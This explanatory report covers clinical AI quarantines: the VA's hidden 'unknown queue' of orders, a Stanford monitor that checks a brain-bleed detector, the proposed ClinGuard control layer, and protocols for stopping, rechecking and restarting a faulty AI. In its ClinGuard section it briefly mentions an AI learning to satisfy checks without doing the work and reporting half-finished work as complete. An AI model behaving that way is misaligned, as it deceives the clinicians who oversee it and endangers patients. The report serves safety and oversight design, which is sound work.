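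| A view of the queue | A dashboard shows that 98% of outputs passed, but staff can't open the other 2% or see which patients they belong to |
| Clinical priority | A suspected blood clot sits below forty entries with harmless formatting faults |

A protocol for returning held cases to clinicians has to cover all four faults, because fixing one doesn't fix the others. For example, a radiologist who is told that an entry has failed may still reasonably assume that someone else is dealing with it.

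VA later asked hospitals to name one person to watch the queue each day and two backups. That meant someone was responsible for the queue even when a colleague was on holiday.

The department may have a related gap in its use of AI. FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds* reports that the same inspectors examined the AI chat tools VA gives its clinicians from October 2025 to February 2026. They were concerned that these tools had no feedback loop and no way to detect patterns of error. VA also could not identify which patient records contained AI-written text, so it could not check those records if a fault was later found.

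### 28 orders or 522

On 23 June 2022, VA officials met the inspectors to discuss a draft of the report. The head of the records programme said that work on the queue was complete and that the queue held 28 orders on average. That morning, the inspectors had run the queue report and found 522 orders at six medical centres.

In a letter two weeks later, Remy said that 28 was Spokane's average for May and that Spokane had only five orders in the queue on the day of the meeting. If both counts are correct, the other five centres held 517 orders, or about 100 each. Spokane had improved greatly since December 2020, but the hospitals that switched later had much of the same problem. This is one more reason to count held outputs site by site, particularly when a site is new.

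A count also doesn't show how long patients have been waiting. If a queue is neither growing nor shrinking:

average wait = number of orders in the queue ÷ number that arrive per day

If a queue holds 28 orders, the average wait is one day when 28 arrive each day, but four weeks when only one does. An average can also hide a single order that has been there for months, so staff need to see the age of the oldest order too.

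### What the department disputed

Remy accepted both of the inspectors' recommendations but argued that the draft contained "material errors or omissions".

He blamed most unfilled orders on human error, such as typing mistakes. The inspectors replied that their evidence did not support this, because the software accepted invalid orders and made them look successful. Clinicians did choose the wrong locations, but the software listed those locations as options and gave clinicians no chance to correct the mistake.

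Remy also objected to the figure of 11,000. He said the radiology orders should not count as unfilled because clinicians had created them by mistake for walk-in patients. The inspectors kept them in the total because radiology staff had to deal with every one. The total fairly measures the queue's contents and the work it caused, but not the number of patients who missed care. Even by Remy's count, 2,512 orders went unfilled, which he attributed to a six-week period when VA staff did not clear the queue and Cerner did not remind them to. A hospital with an AI quarantine could avoid this kind of dispute by counting held outputs and unfinished patient tasks separately.

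The two sides also disagreed about what VA knew beforehand. Cerner produced documents stating that a VA leader had approved the queue in January 2020, and Remy wrote that VHA staff had discussed it at a workshop that year. That leader and their supervisor both told the inspectors they hadn't known about the queue before the switch. Even if a manager did approve it, the clinicians and schedulers in Spokane didn't receive a notice explaining the queue until September 2021.

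Remy's best argument was that the queue was a safety net. When VHA asked its hospital leaders in the Pacific Northwest about removing it, they firmly objected because they now knew how to use it and thought it made patients safer. The inspectors called this a false choice because VA could keep the queue and make it safer. The hospital leaders were probably right that a monitored queue is better than none. Until May 2020, the federal version of the software had no active unknown queue, and the inspectors questioned what had happened to undeliverable orders before then.

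### Refusing an invalid order at the source

VA's older record system, VistA, alerted the clinician to an invalid order and would not accept a signature until the clinician corrected it. Invalid orders therefore never reached a queue.

Refusing an order, where possible, has a clear advantage over holding it, because the clinician is still at the screen, knows the patient and can usually fix the order in seconds. With a held order, someone else has to open the chart weeks later and work out what the clinician wanted. Cerner later moved the new system toward refusal by adding a daily program that removes unusable locations from the list and a warning if the default location won't work.

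But refusal can leave a clinician stuck if nobody has set up the right clinic in the software, because no choice on the list is correct. VA therefore added an option called "VA Needs Scheduling Location", which sends the order to a separate queue for staff to correct. This is still a quarantine, but the clinician chooses it and knows that the order needs more work.

Strictly refusing orders can also stop work at a hospital. VA describes a fault that let staff release orders, including medication orders, without the required doctor's signature. VA tried to block these staff from ordering but reversed the change within 24 hours because work had stopped completely. It then made "proposed order" the default for nurses, so they had to deliberately choose to place an active order.

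Refusing invalid orders also doesn't catch orders that are valid but wrong. In one case, a urologist entered an order from the record of an old visit, and the scheduling task went to primary care. Primary care was a real destination, so a check for invalid destinations would not have stopped the order. Similarly, a schema check doesn't catch a nodule size that a language model invents in the correct format.

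For clinical AI, refusal works best on inputs. If a technician sends a scan with a mismatched date of birth, the software can reject it while the technician is still there to correct it. When a language model fills in a follow-up list overnight, no one is at the screen. If the software rejects the model's output and the retries fail, the task for that patient remains undone, so the hospital still needs a quarantine and someone to clear it.

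### The queue since 2022

The inspectors recommended that VA review why Cerner had not told it about the queue, and that VA evaluate the queue and the process for clearing it. VA OIG closed the first recommendation as "not implemented" in September 2022 and the second as implemented in February 2023.

Neither closure shows that the queue was empty. In *Statement of Deputy Inspector General David Case* (2022), Case told Congress that the queue still held hundreds of orders in July 2022. Oracle announced that it had delivered a fix on 1 August, but in September VA's health chief, Shereef Elnahal, doubted that this had solved the whole problem, according to Federal News Network's *VA ‘not confident’ EHR issues preventing future rollouts are resolved*. In October, VA decided to warn roughly 41,500 veterans that the new system might have delayed their care, according to The Spokesman-Review's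 *VA postpones rollout of computer system tested in Spokane until mid-2023*. That warning covered the whole system, not just the unknown queue.

Elnahal's doubts were justified. By March 2023, VA had listed several other places where orders could get stuck. Over a 90-day period, more than 120,000 notices that future laboratory tests had been cancelled went to a Cerner employee's inbox instead of to the clinicians who had ordered the tests, and nobody opened them. The true number may be higher, because that was the most Spokane could retrieve. VA reports that a software change has fixed this. It had also found orders that failed without reaching any queue, and it planned to use machine learning to look for unusual patterns in the ordering process.

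A missing queue entry can be as dangerous as a hidden one. In a March 2024 report on a patient's death in Columbus, Ohio, VA OIG found that the new system had not sent the patient's missed appointment to a queue for rescheduling. Schedulers therefore received no prompt to act, and they could not have found the patient by checking that queue.

VA halted rollouts in April 2023, with one exception, and resumed them three years later. By November 2026, the system was running at 19 sites, and VA planned to add 26 more in 2027. In MeriTalk's *VA Deputy Says EHRM Is Working and Back on Track* (2026), VA's deputy secretary, Paul Lawrence, says that the department now monitors order queues more closely and has had no critical safety problems since the 2026 launches began.

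MeriTalk's *Congress Grills Oracle Over VA Health Record Costs and Patient Safety* (2026) reports that a member of Congress submitted a letter from an association of VA doctors and dentists at a hearing. She said the letter linked the system to serious harm and six deaths. An Oracle executive told the hearing that the company had not found that the system caused any safety incident after the 2026 launches, but that some reviews were still open.

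The number of safety reports doesn't settle the question either. FedScoop's *VA secretary* quotes a VA nurses' organisation as saying that reports peak at three times their usual level after a hospital switches and stay above normal for at least two years. VA's secretary, Doug Collins, attributes the increase to closer surveillance and a culture of reporting, not to more harm. It would be more informative to know how many orders are in the unknown queue now and how old each one is, but none of these officials or critics gave those figures.

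## Returning diverted cases to clinicians

Spokane's unknown queue kept every order but did not notify anyone who could act on them. Two newer designs focus on that step. A monitor from Stanford University checks each answer from a brain-scan program and suggests how much the radiologist should trust it. ClinGuard, a proposed control layer for AI that coordinates care, passes failures to a person and limits what the AI may do alone. Published tests of both used stored or synthetic records, so they can show whether the software flags the right cases but not whether patients get help sooner.

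### Five models check a sixth

*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for a commercial program designed to detect bleeding in the brain on CT scans. Hospitals can't see inside such a program, so the monitor uses only its outputs. Five other models, trained on up to 18,370 public scans, each classify the same scan as "bleed" or "no bleed", and the monitor counts how many match the commercial program's result.

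| Detector's answer | Models that agree | Radiologist's confidence in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bleed | 5 | Higher than usual |
| Bleed | 3 or 4 | As usual |
| Bleed | 0, 1 or 2 | Lower than usual |
| No bleed | 5 | Higher than usual |
| No bleed | 1 to 4 | As usual |
| No bleed | 0 | Lower than usual |

If confidence is lower than usual, the radiologist can set the detector's answer aside and read the scan in the ordinary way.

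The team tested the monitor on 2,919 past scans, of which 1,315 showed a bleed. The published counts imply that the detector gave 592 wrong answers, including 532 missed bleeds. In 138 of these cases (23%), all five models agreed with the detector's wrong answer, and 117 of the 138 were missed bleeds. Most of the 138 scans showed either a very small bleed or something that looks like blood, such as a calcium deposit.

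Fang and colleagues warn that unanimous agreement on a wrong answer could give a radiologist false confidence. They also found that the models agreed more often when the bleed was large. The monitor is therefore most reassuring about the bleeds a radiologist is least likely to overlook.

### What the flags would find in 1,000 scans

Nearly half of the test scans showed a bleed, compared with about 6.5% of scans in Stanford's emergency units, so the team recalculated its results for lower rates. The table applies these results to 1,000 scans, 50 of which show a bleed, and covers the roughly 935 for which the detector would output "no bleed".

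| Models that agree with "no bleed" | Scans | Missed bleeds among them |
|---|---|---|
| All 5 | 506 | 4 |
| 1 to 4 | 411 | 12 |
| None (flagged) | 18 | 4 |

Fang and colleagues conclude that the flags aren't worthwhile here, because the rate of false flags (1.4%) exceeds the gain in accuracy (0.41%). But that comparison gives a wasted second look the same weight as a missed haemorrhage. By the table's figures, a radiologist would look more closely at 18 scans and find four bleeds, which many emergency departments would probably accept. The larger problem is the 16 missed bleeds the monitor doesn't flag.

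Flags on "bleed" answers catch errors more efficiently. In the same 1,000 scans, the detector would report about 65 bleeds, and about 36 of them would be false alarms. The monitor would flag 13 of the 65 reports, including about 11 of the detector's false alarms.

All these gains assume that the radiologist corrects every flagged error. A later policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), reports that the monitor's performance also differed by gender, age and race. To measure these differences, a hospital would need labelled scans from its own patients. It would also need a new set of five models for each new task.

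### ClinGuard and the level of autonomy

Wu and colleagues want ClinGuard to evaluate a single failure, such as an overdue task, an undelivered message or a missing acknowledgement, as soon as it arrives. It also checks for patterns across many cases, such as a shift in the input data or a gap between patient groups, over a rolling window that is normally seven days long. Either a single failure or a pattern can automatically reduce the AI's autonomy, but only a single failure can stop an action that is already under way.

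The AI can have one of three levels of autonomy. At level 2, it can complete certain low-risk administrative tasks alone. At level 1, a person has to approve each action, and at level 0, the AI only writes drafts. ClinGuard can lower the level if it has approved all of the AI's proposals and the hospital hasn't recently changed its policies, because the AI may have learned to satisfy the checks without doing the work.

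Lowering the level protects patients only if someone is free to approve the actions. If the AI had been completing 400 tasks a day and each approval took one minute, a drop from level 2 to level 1 would create nearly seven hours of work a day.

| Part of ClinGuard | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Checks on each proposed action, and the audit log | Tested on stored and synthetic records |
| Emergency stop | Took 0.13 milliseconds in a bench test |
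| Automatic reductions in autonomy | Built, but not tried in live use |
| Monitoring of patterns | Calculated on past examples only |
| Writing to a commercial record system | Not built |
| Effect on patients and workload | Not tested; a trial at Duke University is planned |

For the bench test, Wu and colleagues inserted five kinds of fault into 300 proposals for moving patients to nursing facilities. ClinGuard caught 91.1% of the 1,000 faulty versions based on synthetic records and 87.4% of the 500 based on real ones. In the synthetic set, it caught at least 99% of each of four kinds of fault, including invented policy numbers and half-finished work reported as complete.

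The score for missing documents was only 56.5%, mainly because the original proposals already lacked the same documents. ClinGuard approved no proposals in the bench tests, so the tests can't show how often it would approve good proposals. The researchers designed the faults themselves, and three of the researchers have a patent application pending.

ClinGuard rejects a workflow unless it has a named owner and a route for escalation. Although the software handles coordination rather than diagnosis, this rule would suit any quarantine.

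### A protocol for one diverted case

In ClinGuard's worked example, a nursing facility has four hours to acknowledge a referral before the task goes to a case manager. Four hours would be far too long for a suspected brain haemorrhage, so a hospital needs a separate time limit for each kind of case. The table shows a proposed protocol for two hypothetical cases, an emergency department head scan and the outpatient nodule entry with the fabricated 9 mm measurement.

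| Step | Suspected haemorrhage | Outpatient nodule | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named owner | Radiologist on duty | Chest radiologist on duty | Evidence: Spokane's queue had no owner |
| Deadline | 20 minutes after the scan | Two working days | Judgement, informed by research on lung clots |
| Notice | Emergency doctor | Staff who run the follow-up list | Evidence: Spokane's clinicians received no notice |
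| Reviewer sees first | The scan and the reason for it | The CT report and the scan | Evidence on automation bias; the order is judgement |
| Acknowledgement | Within 5 minutes | By the end of the day | Judgement |
| Backup | Second radiologist, by phone | Another radiologist the next morning | Evidence that delays are more common at night; the timing is judgement |
| Disposition | After the emergency doctor has the result | After the correct entry is on the list | Judgement |

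Emergency physicians preferred the 20-minute limit for suspected lung clots, according to research cited in the Salzburg study. That doesn't show how quickly a brain haemorrhage scan needs to be read, so a hospital's stroke and emergency teams should set the limit themselves.

The software should set a case's urgency from the original request, such as "emergency head CT", not from the quarantined output. If a detector misses a bleed, its output will be "no bleed", and a queue sorted by that output would put the patient last.

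Suppose a man who takes blood thinners falls at home, and the emergency department finishes his head scan at 02:06. The detector's result is "no bleed", but the results from all five monitoring models disagree with it. At 02:08 the software withholds the detector's result and assigns the case to the radiologist on duty. The emergency doctor's screen shows "AI result withheld, radiologist to read by 02:26". Without that notice, the doctor might take the absence of an alert as a sign that there is no bleed.

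The radiologist is performing a procedure and doesn't respond. At 02:13 the software phones the second radiologist, who acknowledges the case, opens the scan at 02:17 and sees a thin layer of blood. She phones the emergency doctor at 02:21, and he repeats the finding back to her. She then closes the event as "rejected" and files her own report.

The deadline runs from the end of the scan, because the patient has been waiting since then. If it ran from when the software held the output, a slow check or several retries could add minutes that would not count as a delay. Acknowledgement needs its own limit because it shows only that someone has seen the message. The record should therefore also include when the reviewer opened the case, as in the expanded MedLog entry.

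Naming a backup clinician matters most at night. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (2026) cites earlier reports that delays in reading scans are more common during night shifts, busy periods and staff shortages.

The closest guidance for the final phone call is the Croatian advice that laboratories report critical values immediately. Having the doctor repeat the result is a sensible precaution that takes seconds.

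The nodule case doesn't need to be handled this quickly. The person responsible for it can deal with all the day's held entries in one sitting, which avoids interrupting urgent work. But the event should stay open until the correct entry is on the follow-up list, not just until the radiologist rejects "9 mm".

### Whether the reviewer should see the rejected output

A reviewer who sees the output "no bleed" before opening the scan may be more likely to miss a bleed. For this reason, Abou Mrad and colleagues want an AI judge's verdict hidden from auditors. They cite the mammography study in which wrong suggestions misled experienced radiologists. The same reasoning supports hiding a held output from the reviewer before they read the scan.

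There are good arguments for showing reviewers the output. It may be right, as 14 of the 18 flagged "no bleed" answers in the table would be. A detector that reports a bleed may also have marked the suspicious part of the scan, which makes a small bleed easier to see. A "failed validation" label might reduce automation bias, or it might lead reviewers to dismiss correct outputs. The mammography result doesn't settle this, because it concerns wrong suggestions in general and not outputs that a check has already rejected.

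A reasonable compromise is for the reviewer to look at the source first, record a finding, and then open the rejected output. If the output changes her mind, she can amend the finding, and the log keeps both versions. This takes a little longer, but her first reading is independent and she can still use any helpful marks the AI made on the scan. In an urgent case, she should phone the doctor with her first finding before she opens the output.

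The order matters less when the output failed only because of its format, since the reviewer has to see an overlong comment, for example, to shorten it. She should still compare the comment with the report.

### How reliable clinician review is

The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before acting on them. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) argues that this shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, and that patients can't rely on their review as a failsafe.

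In the article's example, a specialist judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. If the specialist accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify her decision, and she may be liable if the AI turns out to be right. Accepting the AI's answer is often easier, even for a doctor who has correctly spotted the mistake.

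Reviewers also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an audit of 124 urology consultations in which an AI auditor flagged possible problems. Three academic urologists read the same transcripts and applied the same guidelines, but their agreement on which flags were meaningful was only slight to fair. Whether a held case is released or rejected may therefore depend on who reviews it. A hospital could measure this by having a second person review some held cases without seeing the first decision.

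Clinician review is still useful. Wrong AI suggestions are probably less likely to mislead reviewers who record their own reading first. Review is probably weakest when a doctor has to approve hundreds of plausible outputs a day, nearly all of them correct. With a quarantine, the doctor has to check far fewer cases, but more closely, and may then trust the released outputs too much.

### How many people it takes

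The invented CT service produces 400 outputs a day. Assume that a reviewer needs five minutes for each diverted case.

| Situation | Cases for people each day | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Normal day, 2% held | 8 | 40 minutes |
| Mass failure, 60% held | 240 | 20 hours |
| AI switched off | 400 | 33 hours 20 minutes |

Five minutes is only an assumption. At the 19 minutes per order of Spokane's more thorough harm review, 240 cases would take 76 hours.

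A daily total also hides how long each patient waits. During the mass failure, about 10 cases an hour reach the reviewer and take up 50 minutes of that hour. If cases arrive at random and each takes exactly five minutes, then:

average wait = 5 minutes × share of time busy ÷ (2 × share of time free)

The reviewer is busy five-sixths of the time, so the average wait before a review starts is 5 × (5/6) ÷ (2/6), or 12.5 minutes. That might be acceptable, but if each case took six minutes instead of five, the reviewer would be busy all the time and the queue would keep growing.

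Switching the AI off creates even more work, because people then also have to handle the outputs that would have passed. It may still be the right decision. If 60% of outputs fail validation, the 40% that pass come from the same faulty system, and nobody knows how many of them are wrong.

### A protocol for a mass failure

Hospitals already plan for the loss of their computer systems. The *SAFER Guides* (2025), US safety recommendations for electronic health records, include a guide to planned and unplanned outages and a revised guide to organisational responsibilities that now covers AI. During an AI failure, unlike an outage, the screens keep working, so staff may not realise that anything has changed.

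| Step | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Any clinician or technician on duty can switch the AI off | Existing laboratory practice |
| Return | Every case goes back to the ordinary human route | Standard practice in trials and outages |
| Order the backlog | Staff take the case with the nearest clinical deadline first | Judgement, supported by what happened in Spokane |
| Recheck | Staff review results released since the AI last passed a test | Judgement, based on advice for cyberattacks |
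| Tell | Clinicians, the vendor and anyone else affected receive a notice | Official guidance |
| Restart | One named person decides, using criteria set in advance | Proposals that nobody has tested in a hospital |

**Stopping the AI.** One hospital laboratory group lets any technician suspend automatic release. An unnecessary stop wastes staff time, but a late one can harm patients, so it should be easy to stop the AI and harder to restart it. In ClinGuard's bench test, the emergency stop took a fraction of a millisecond, so any delay will come from people who aren't sure whether they are allowed to use it.

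The stop should affect only the AI, so that work doesn't halt the way it did when VA blocked some staff from placing orders. Radiologists must still be able to read scans and add patients to the follow-up list by hand. If other software uses the AI's outputs, for example to book appointments, someone has to stop that use too. The Health Sector Coordinating Council, a US body for health-care security, covers "cascading failure analysis" and manual fallback procedures in its guide to AI.

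The worklist should show a message such as "AI off since 09:30. Unmarked scans have not been analysed." In Salzburg, scans that the AI hadn't analysed looked the same as scans it had cleared. Hospitals should also remove any priority that the faulty AI gave to patients still waiting, and order them by the original request again.

Some staff may have to take back diverted cases without their usual means of communication. *Patient Safety Alert Issue 32 Cybersecurity*, from the American patient safety organisation AMC PSO, recommends planning several backup methods of communication and preparing the people who will make decisions during an outage. A hospital could add AI failures to the same plan, so that staff know in advance who is in charge.

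**Ordering the backlog.** Suppose 40 cases are waiting, three of them emergencies, and one reviewer takes five minutes for each. If she works in order of arrival, the last emergency could wait 3 hours and 20 minutes. If she takes the emergencies first, she finishes all three within 15 minutes. This works only if the list shows how urgent each case is, which staff in Spokane could find out only by opening the patient's chart.

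### Rechecking results released before the alarm

The fault may have begun before the alarm that alerted the hospital to it. AMC PSO advises hospitals responding to a cyberattack to assume at first that all their systems are compromised. The equivalent for an AI failure is to doubt every output released since the AI last passed a test.

In the invented service, a faulty update takes effect at 9:00 and the alarm goes off at about 9:30. Suppose the hospital reruns a fixed set of old reports every morning, and the AI passed at 6:00. It has released about 52 outputs since that check, and rechecking them all would take just over four hours. If staff can see from the log that the failures began with the 9:00 update, they can start with the three or so outputs released after it. They should recheck these at once, because clinicians may already be using them.

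Faults that are detected slowly take much more work to put right. When the failure rate rose from 2% to 3%, the CUSUM raised the alarm on the sixth day. By then the service had released around 2,330 outputs, and rechecking them all would take 194 hours.

The hospital could first recheck the cases where a mistake would do the most harm. It could also check a random sample to decide whether to review the rest. But by the 3/*n* rule, even if reviewers found no errors in 150 outputs, up to about 46 of the 2,330 could still be wrong.

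A quicker method is to run the same reports through the last version of the model that worked, and have people read only those where the answers differ. If 5% differ, they would have about 116 cases to read, which would take just under ten hours. The hospital can do this only if it has kept the inputs and can still run the old version. The comparison also misses any error that both versions make.

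### Who needs to know

Clinicians who received the released results should be notified first, because they may be about to act on them. Each clinician needs a list of their own affected patients and needs to know whether someone is already rechecking those patients' results. A message to everyone that "some AI results may be inaccurate" would be of little use. Patients should also be told if the fault may have changed their care.

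AHRQ advises hospitals to define AI-related safety events, set up clear internal routes for reporting and investigating them, and give frontline staff a way to flag doubtful outputs. The vendor contract should also set a deadline for reporting any fault the vendor finds first, since other hospitals may be using the same version. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide includes such notification terms among its vendor management topics.

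### What to show before restarting

A low failure rate doesn't by itself prove that the AI is safe to restart, because someone could have lowered the rate by loosening a check. ClinGuard's rules require anyone who changes a policy or threshold to rerun stored cases and review those that were blocked before but would now be allowed, and those that were allowed but would now be blocked. A hospital should do the same after any repair, and also rerun the outputs that failed.

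A repair can also cause harm elsewhere. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study in which new instructions reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points, as scored by an AI judge, but also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model.

To catch this kind of damage, they recommend comparing the changed system with the version it would replace, on cases not used during development. The assessors shouldn't know which system produced which output. Once the results guide further repairs, those cases no longer provide an independent test, so a second repair attempt needs new ones.

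The next step could be a silent day, on which the repaired AI processes every report but releases nothing. Staff have to do all 400 cases by hand that day, about 33 hours of work, but the hospital can then compare the AI's outputs with theirs. If the checks hold 17 or more of the 400 outputs, that would trigger the daily alarm, and the AI should stay off.

In the invented service, about 1% of the outputs that pass validation are wrong even when the system is working normally. If the hospital required 300 of these outputs to contain no errors, a normal system would fail the test about 95% of the time. If it allowed up to six errors, a normal system would pass about 97% of the time, and one with an error rate of 4% would pass only about 4% of the time. Someone has to choose the limit before seeing the results, or there will be pressure to accept whatever the test finds.

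Abou Mrad and colleagues also want rollback criteria, which are conditions set in advance for withdrawing the new version after release. These could be stricter for the first week, when another fault is most likely. The hospital could also restart one site at a time and begin with outpatient cases, where a person has longer to notice an error.

### Keeping the human route usable

All of these steps assume that clinicians can still do the work. If an AI has filled in the follow-up list for three years, some of the radiologists may never have done it themselves. AHRQ points to aviation, where autopilots turned pilots into supervisors in the 1970s and 1980s. At first this led to missed warnings, too much trust in the machine and a loss of manual skills. Airlines and researchers reduced these problems with better design, clearer accountability and training.

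The audit sample can also give clinicians practice. Suppose ten radiologists each fill in one randomly chosen entry by hand every day before seeing the AI's version. At five minutes per entry, this takes 50 minutes of staff time a day and gives the hospital an independent estimate of the AI's error rate. Hospitals also need drills for running the whole service by hand, which happens less often. AMC PSO's *EHR Downtime* recommends that every clinician take part in a drill, and that hospitals hold drills at different times and in different places, because a plan that works on a weekday morning may fail on a Sunday night.

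Idle capacity is harder to justify, because a mass failure takes 30 times as much review time as a normal day and hospitals are unlikely to pay two or three radiologists to wait for one. *When Healthcare Systems Go Dark*, by the patient safety organisation ECRI, lists overtime among the costs of recovering from an outage.

A hospital can manage with fewer staff if it decides in advance which work can wait. Suppose 40 of the 400 daily cases are urgent. With the AI off, those 40 would take 3 hours and 20 minutes, which the staff on duty might manage if they postponed some routine work. The other 360 would take 30 hours, but a patient whose next scan is three months away can safely wait several days for an entry on the follow-up list.

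Postponing work is only practical during a short failure. If the AI stays off for a week, the backlog grows by 30 hours a day and reaches 210 hours. Before a hospital gives the AI another task, it should work out how many days it could manage with the AI off.
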